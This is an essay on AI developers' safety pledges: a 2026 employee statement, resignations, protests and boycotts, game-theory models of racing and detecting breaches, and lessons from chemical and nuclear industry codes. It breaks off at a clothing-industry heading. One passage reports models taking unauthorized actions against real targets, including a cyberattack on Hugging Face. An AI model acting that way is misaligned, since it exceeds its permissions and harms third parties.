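In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting the speed of progress without stopping it.

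Unlike the Maven letter, this statement made no demands of an employer. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it posed no threat to management. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

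Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to their employees' concerns. At the time, both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions against real targets, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and these incidents alone could explain the pauses. By 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

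Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the 27-year-old researcher had signed the July statement and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers still at AI companies to consider calling for different conditions.

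In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He did not accuse the company of breaking a pledge. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the views of Coxon's thread at 169 million after five days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had been giving the same warning since 2023. This time, however, current colleagues backed it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science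 at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

The public was also more willing to listen. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this to earlier events that year, including the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs. Lichtenberg points to anger over data centers and to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

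Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) links their change of tone to the midterm elections, then 51 days away, and suggests that self-restraint might be the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

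It is uncertain how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei had signed the July statement, so the resignation may have affected when he spoke more than what he thought. Altman announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was already slipping toward the following year.

### Whether to leave or stay

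Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants others to follow Coxon. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He admits that he long ignored such arguments because he loved his research. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

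The blogger Scott Alexander has made the best-known case against a policy of "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Alexander wants to keep open the option that the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can. They would then use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds the economic argument that monitoring and delay are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

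*Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this plan is in practice the same as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate, because both groups believe they are the good ones and should therefore go faster. The objection is serious because every company in a race can reason this way, and Bengio notes that each American developer does claim to be the only one that would use the technology morally.

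Most of the case against SURA, however, concerns a whole company stopping, and one researcher quitting does not make a company lose its lead. The effect of an individual's resignation depends a lot on who would take over the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes colleagues who fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people" will take their place. When replacements are hard to find, losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon slows the company down, but losing a safety researcher may make its models more dangerous. When replacements are easy to find, a resignation matters mainly for the attention it attracts, and Sharma's shows that few people can count on an audience like Coxon's.

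Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and published his reasons about two weeks later. He thinks politicians will not find the will to restrain AI as long as nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

### Hunger strikes, boycotts and data centers

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop developing more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asking only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Both men ended their strikes without getting what they asked for.

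In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. That was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it did not bind Google, and nothing connects it to the hunger strike. In March protesters marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives for the same conditional pledge.

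The condition makes the request easy to grant, since a chief executive who agrees doesn't have to do anything until every rival has agreed too. It also makes the request less inspiring. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests with such hedged demands "can only rally so many people".

The largest boycott, QuitGPT, started in early 2026 over a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a group that supports President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department. Hours earlier, the government had moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on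 the day before. Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's download chart.

A few days later OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its contract, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". This is the closest customers have come to changing a developer's policy, but employees and legal commentators had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone. The boycott may also have had little effect on use. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and a one-day jump in deletions doesn't show how many of them stayed away.

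Opposition to data centers has cost the industry much more. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Many opponents care more about their bills than about dangerous models. In one survey, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. The campaigns have not asked for safety pledges, so the blocked and delayed projects are not a penalty for breaking them.

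### How far the comparison with food companies holds

Campaigners who fail with Google have fewer other companies to try than the egg campaigners did, and several of those companies had the same gaps in their safety reports. AI developers' conduct is also harder to see than a grocer's. Anyone could check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had a model card, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the UK institute had tested the model before release until Google said so. They know even less about models that a company uses only internally.

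How much a demand would hurt a developer's business matters at least as much. A safety report adds little to the expense of a frontier model, and Google's reports did improve. A pause could make a developer lose its market position, and no outside campaign has won a unilateral promise to pause. The British chicken campaign had much the same pattern of results.

Many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude in a weekend, which suggests that chatbots are no harder to switch than egg brands. Switching would be harder for businesses that have built their software around one developer's models. But a customer who objects to the AI race itself gains little by switching, because the other leading models also come from companies in the race. The egg campaigns could send shoppers to a store that had stopped selling eggs from caged hens.

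AI developers depend on a small number of skilled people whom their rivals would gladly hire. Current or former employees were central to the two cases in which pressure most clearly worked, the weapons pledge and the end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. Food companies had no comparable group of hard-to-replace workers who cared about hens. The later history of the weapons pledge suggests that this leverage lasts only as long as employees are willing and able to use it.

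Developers are also more exposed to politics than most egg buyers were. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, which meant telling investors about the risks of their technology, perhaps including human extinction. Developers need land, power and permits for their data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry to their states, but over the summer of 2026 both moved to pause or restrict new data centers.

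## When a company gains by keeping its pledge

Campaigners, employees and politicians can punish a developer for breaking a pledge. But a developer may also keep its pledge without that pressure, as long as its rivals keep theirs, because all of them could lose from a race that leaves no time to make AI systems safe. Economists and computer scientists study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models are simple and most of the numbers are invented, so they can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do, but they help researchers work out which facts matter, such as how soon rivals would notice a breach.

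### Two developers and two kinds of game

Suppose two developers have each promised to spend extra months testing a model before releasing it. Each can restrain itself by keeping the promise, or race by breaking it. The table shows what one company earns, in arbitrary units, in two versions of the game.

| The company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 8 | 8 |
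| Restrains itself | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains itself | 10 | 6 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company earns more by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 8 if both had restrained themselves.

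The assurance game differs in only one number. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 6, perhaps because a model developed in a hurry is likely to cause an expensive accident. Each company prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, because neither company would gain by changing its conduct alone.

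A pledge can do much more in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a company races only because it fears that its rival will, and a believable promise removes that fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that fully believes its rival's promise still earns more by breaking its own, so the pledge needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. Even in the assurance game, a promise alone may not be convincing, because a company that intends to race also wants its rival to trust it, since it then gets 6 instead of 2. A company's promise is more convincing if the company has already given something up to carry it out.

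Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out how much trust a company needs. If it thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p, it compares the average payoff from restraint with the average payoff from racing. With the assurance numbers, restraint is better if

8p + 0(1 − p) > 6p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than one half. If restraining itself alone brought the company 1 instead of 0, a probability of just over one third would do. In the prisoner's dilemma no probability is high enough.

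The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain from mutual restraint, a small loss from being the only one to hold back, a small gain from being the only one to race, and a heavy loss when everyone races. They assume that being first is worth a lot, but admit that this may be wrong. A company that arrives second can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and if it loses little by arriving second, it has little reason to race.

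### How danger changes the game

A developer's own risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race, taken from work by Domingos and Han, in which a careless company advances 1.5 steps per round and a careful one advances 1. The careless company also earns more per round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a careful rival and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against a careless one. Its only disadvantage is its own growing risk of disaster.

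For a game with these payoffs, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares companies that are always careful with companies that never are. Two careful companies earn 59 each over the whole race. A careless company facing a careful one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so it earns more on average than a careful company would if its chance of avoiding disaster is above 59/121.6, or 48.5 percent. When the risk of disaster is below 51.5 percent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be careless. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent they are in an assurance game, and above 92.1 percent both are careful.

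These thresholds are high because the winner's prize is large and the loser gets almost nothing. A developer in this game would accept an even chance of ruin. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so it can't show how much risk a society should tolerate.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let developers choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to another and 1 if losing would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any of them is, the probability of disaster is

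1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50 percent risk and five teams an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. The risk also falls as μ rises, because a team with a big lead in skill gains little by skimping on safety.

The teams are in more danger if they know how capable everyone is. The risk for the two fully hostile teams rises from 50 to 67 percent, since a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The teams in this model choose their safety level only once and can't respond to anything they learn later, so the result may not justify secrecy between real developers. Real developers release one AI system after another, so information about a rival also gives them a chance to react if it breaks its pledge.

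### How soon rivals notice a breach

When companies deal with each other month after month, one that races today may lose its rival's restraint tomorrow. Let T be what it earns per month by racing unnoticed, R what it earns under mutual restraint, and P what it earns once its rival has found out and cooperation has ended. A payoff one month from now is worth d times the same payoff today, where d is less than 1. If the rival takes L months to notice, those months make up a share 1 − d^L of the total value of the future, and all the later months make up d^L. The company keeps its pledge if

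R ≥ (1 − d^L)T + d^L P

or, rearranged,

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma, T = 10, R = 8 and P = 2, the right side is 2/8, or 0.25. If d = 0.9, the left side is 0.254 after 13 months and 0.229 after 14, so the pledge holds if the lag is 13 months or less. Two companies that would race in a single round can therefore restrain themselves indefinitely.

The result is sensitive to the payoffs and to d. If racing unnoticed brings 20 a month instead of 10, the pledge survives a lag of at most three months. If P is 6, so that the company loses less when cooperation ends, the longest lag the pledge survives is six months. It is also six months if d falls to 0.8. A company will use a low d if it is impatient or if it expects somebody to win the race soon, because a rival that has lost for good can no longer retaliate.

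*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines detection with the danger of disaster. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop their models, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no risk until the better model gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, but from then on a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time. The companies are "pacing" if they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

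Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous racing is, which the two economists express as a constant rate of disaster, λ. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing. If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, they are in an assurance game, where pacing and racing are both equilibria. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not.

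When α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

An example in the paper shows why a company may not slow down first, even if both companies would be better off pacing. A company with a small lead can wait for its rival to catch up and then go back to racing, or race from the beginning. If the rival races throughout, waiting earns the leader 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit and racing earns it 0.345. Racing earns only about 1.5 percent more, but that is enough to make the leader race.

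Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company can hide a new model until it releases it. During this lag, a company that cheats can race unseen and build a lead that its rival may never close. Joint racing is always an equilibrium in this version. In the middle range of danger, pacing is also an equilibrium, but only if the lag is short enough. If a racing company gains one unit of capability per unit of time and future profits lose value at a rate of 3 per unit of time, their formula gives the longest lag that allows pacing as about 0.6 units when λ is 0.9 and less than 0.1 when λ is 0.6. Companies that see less danger in racing therefore need to watch each other more closely.

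The practical proposal is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's work. If they report on AI models before release, rivals learn of a breach sooner, and the developer gains less by cheating. This could work without fines, since the penalty is that the rival starts racing too. But the theoretical model has only two companies, both of which know how dangerous racing is. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will act as if λ were low, whatever its true value.

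The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival states, but a similar problem could arise between companies. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret restart after two years would close the same gap in 5.7 months. Closer monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but it costs more, and after 18.9 months it is no longer worth the cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The scenario is invented, but it gives reason to doubt that monitoring that is adequate at the start of a pause will stay adequate.

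### How many developers will sign

With more than two developers, a company can also stay out of the pledge and let the others bear the cost. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, which no country has to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out a simple version of Barrett's model that applies equally well to companies.

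Each company that restrains itself pays a cost c and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit b. Since b is less than c, no company would do it alone. With s signatories, each signatory gets bs − c and each outsider gets bs. Take six developers, with c = 5 and b = 2:

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 7 |
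| 2 | −1 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 6 | 7 | – | 42 |

If all six companies show restraint, each gets 7, but this is not stable. A company that leaves gets 10 as long as the other five carry on, and they would, because they get 5 each by carrying on and 0 by giving up. A second company can then leave and get 8 instead of 5, and a third can get 6 instead of 3. The departures stop when three signatories remain. If one of them left, it would get 0 instead of 1, because the other two would get −1 each by carrying on and so would give up as well.

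The stable group is therefore the smallest one that covers its own costs, and its size is c/b rounded up to a whole number. Here c/b is 2.5, so three companies sign and get 1 each, while the three free riders get 6 each.

The formula implies that more companies sign when full restraint would gain each of them less. If c were 11, all six would sign, but each would gain only 1. If c were 3, full restraint would be worth 9 to each company, yet only two would sign. Barrett drew the same general conclusion about countries from his work on treaties. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he found that full cooperation can fail with three countries on some problems and succeed with 200 on others. A long list of signatories may therefore mean only that the pledge requires little.

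A participation threshold, a minimum number of signatories below which nobody is bound, could in principle solve the problem. If the six developers agree that the pledge takes effect only when all of them have signed, a company that refuses gets 0 instead of 10, because the pledge fails. Signing gets it 7, so every company should sign.

The threshold works only if a company that refuses to sign believes the others would give up. Once five have signed, they can get 5 each by going ahead without the sixth, or nothing by sticking to the rule. They would gain by dropping the threshold, and the sixth company knows it. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, judges that such threats are not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that a threshold may still help parties to coordinate.

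The threat to abandon a pledge is more believable if one company outside it would spoil the benefit for everyone. If five developers delay a dangerous kind of model and the sixth releases it anyway, the delay may achieve nothing. Each of the five would then lose 5 for no benefit, so they really would abandon the delay. A threshold of six therefore suits a pledge to delay models better than one to share safety research, which is useful even if a company stays out.

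Signatories could also punish free riders, but punishment usually hurts the companies that carry it out too. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that deterring a larger breach takes a heavier punishment, and the threat of a heavier punishment is less credible. When there are three or more parties, their ability to renegotiate after a breach also makes deterrence harder. If mutual restraint is worth 8 a month to each company and racing only 2, they will be tempted to forgive the culprit and start again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear punishment. Parties may respond by writing a weaker agreement that everyone is willing to join and keep. Full participation can then hide the free riding, since every party does too little.

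Barrett argued that an agreement strong enough to stop countries from staying out can easily stop its members from cheating. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this is true only if members can see what the others do. In the example with six developers, a signatory that secretly cheats saves the 5 that restraint costs and loses 2 in benefit, so it gains 3. If an inspector checks each signatory with a probability of one in four, the fine must be at least 12 to make cheating unprofitable. The signatories also have to pay the inspector. If each pays 2, its total cost rises to 7. Three companies can no longer cover their costs, so the stable group grows to four. Paying for enforcement can therefore increase participation, although it also makes some agreements too expensive to be worth forming.

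### Penalties only for companies that signed

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. Each is free not to make a safety pledge, but faces a penalty if it makes one and breaks it. Ignoring safety is cheaper and s times as fast, but a company that does so loses everything if a disaster occurs.

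Without pledges, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones:

- Below 33 percent, carelessness is better for the two companies together, and they choose it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes them careless.
- Above 78 percent, they are careful without any pledge.

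Han and colleagues then let the companies agree in advance to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a company that keeps its word can punish a partner that doesn't by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher. If punishment slows the partner a lot and the punisher only a little, companies that pledge, comply and punish violators become the most common type in the lower part of the middle zone, where pledges are needed. At low risk, most companies openly decline to pledge and nobody punishes them. A penalty for all careless companies, by contrast, would also discourage risks that are worth taking in the model. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

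If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some companies sign the pledge and then ignore safety. This case is closer to the promises AI developers made to governments in 2023 and 2024, which carried no penalty. It is also unclear how one developer could slow down another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation, which works only if customers or recruits care about it.

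The model is seriously limited as a guide to policy because it includes only the interests of the companies in the race. By that measure, carelessness is "collectively preferred" even at a 30 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster could kill people outside the race, the acceptable risk would be far lower and the case for leaving non-signatories unpunished much weaker. The simulations also use 100 players who copy whoever is doing well, whereas there are only a few frontier developers.

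### The race to the top

All these models assume that safety puts a company at a disadvantage in the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety can also bring rewards, and that a company can use them to get its rivals to follow. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, recruits and customers favor the company for it, and competitors adopt the practice to avoid losing them.

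His main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This account is plausible, since developers compete hard for a small number of skilled people. But it comes from the head of the company that benefits most from the argument, and he does not identify the practices or the companies that copied them. The history of safety frameworks partly fits his account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul pledge. But governments were asking for such policies at the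 same time, so imitation cannot explain all of it. The QuitGPT boycott of early 2026, when many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude, provides better evidence about customers.

In the example with six developers, a company that restrains itself loses 5 and gets 2 back, so rewards from recruits and customers would have to make up the other 3. If they did, each company would restrain itself whatever the others did, and nobody would need a joint pledge. A few good hires might be enough reward for publishing a safety report, which costs little. The reward for delaying a flagship model by a year would have to make up for lost sales and perhaps a lost lead.

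The practice also has to be visible. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A bank that uses a chatbot has good reason to pay for accurate answers, but little reason to pay extra for protecting strangers from a biological weapon. Recruits understand the technology better than most customers, but they usually learn how a company treats its unreleased models only after joining. The race to the top is therefore most likely to spread practices that are cheap or easy to see, such as publishing a framework, and gives much less support to costly precautions inside the company.

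Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, although being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that follows this strategy must keep building better models to stay influential, and its rivals may hurry to catch up.

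## How industry codes fared with and without penalties

The models of repeated dealings predict that a joint pledge will last if rivals soon notice a breach and the company responsible ends up worse off. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, clothing brands and banks all wrote their own codes, which provide a rough test of this prediction. Clothing companies wrote two codes for factories in the same country, one strict and one weaker.

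| Code | What members had to do | Who checked | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, from 1989) | Adopt set management practices and choose their own targets | The company itself; outside auditors as well from 2005 | Expulsion, though the association had expelled nobody by 2000 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (from 1979) | Meet operating standards and accept inspections | Visiting teams of experienced plant staff | A poor grade, dearer insurance, pressure on the board, referral to the regulator |
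| Bangladesh Accord (clothing, from 2013) | Make supplier factories repair fire, electrical and structural hazards | Engineers independent of the brands | Arbitration brought by trade unions |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (2013–2018) | Much the same repairs | Inspectors working for a company-led body | No claim that unions could bring |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021–2025) | Choose and publish targets for cutting the emissions they finance | The alliance's own staff | Removal from the list of members |

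### Chemicals

Gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish one from another. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. A careful company could do little about this alone, so in October 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

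The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular result. Members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but each decided how much to reduce. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to verify.

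To find out whether members still cut pollution faster than other companies, King and Lenox used the reports that US plants must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers calculated each plant's emissions as

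E = Σ w_c e_c

where e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that the plant released and w_c is a weight for how toxic it is. The weight is 1 divided by the smallest spill that a plant must report to the government, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

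Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than nonmembers. The gap was 0.045 a year on the study's standardized scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. After the program began, the yearly rate at which nonmembers cut total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points.

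King and Lenox also tried a method that looks only at changes within each company. With this method, the difference between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Their evidence that members did no better than nonmembers is therefore stronger than their evidence that members did worse. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who didn't compare the two groups could have concluded that the program worked.

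This kind of comparison can mislead if companies join for reasons connected with their pollution. A company might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce and wants help, so the program isn't the cause of its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If Dow Chemical is under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the program. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from membership.

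The published version of their study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Since pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, joining canceled roughly four years of progress. King and Lenox had suggested that membership could have this effect by making a company look responsible, which relieves the outside pressure that would otherwise have made it clean up.

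The same two economists found that the program worked much better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar nonmembers, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast is that companies will follow good advice on preventing explosions without being forced to, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own staff, whereas the neighbors bear much of the harm from emissions.

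Responsible Care also seems to have protected members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies in the industry more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. If a code can restore an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution, members have less reason to add penalties later.

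From 2005 the association required every member to pay independent auditors to certify it, which allowed researchers to compare results before and after. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not limit its emissions, so a plant could pass and still pollute as much as before.

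The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, gives a more favorable account. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall in the most serious category of process safety events since 2017. But it gives no figures for nonmembers, and the earlier studies showed how important it is to compare members with them.

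### Nuclear power

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They pay for it and help write its standards, but they also gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change", according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants.

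INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced operators on loan from other companies, who know where to look for problems. The team gives the plant a numerical grade and explains its findings to the utility's chief executive. The grades also come up when the industry's chief executives meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose companies would suffer from an accident there. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, put the involvement of chief executives first among five reasons why INPO works.

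The public does not see INPO's inspection reports. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether INPO is too lenient.

If a utility doesn't fix a problem, INPO can take the matter to its board. Slides from a talk at CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe leadership changes and plant shutdowns that followed such pressure. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces the industry's willingness to accept inspection to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes all operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Each utility therefore has money at stake in how well the others run their reactors.

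INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. According to King and Lenox, it had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat allows INPO to be strict even though it has no legal power.

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the organization and gave it more authority. By 2010, INPO's leaders were presenting it as an example to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

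Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives the utilities most of the credit. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving no nonmembers for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Regulation also meant that utilities faced less competition than most companies, so a plant that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

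### Clothing

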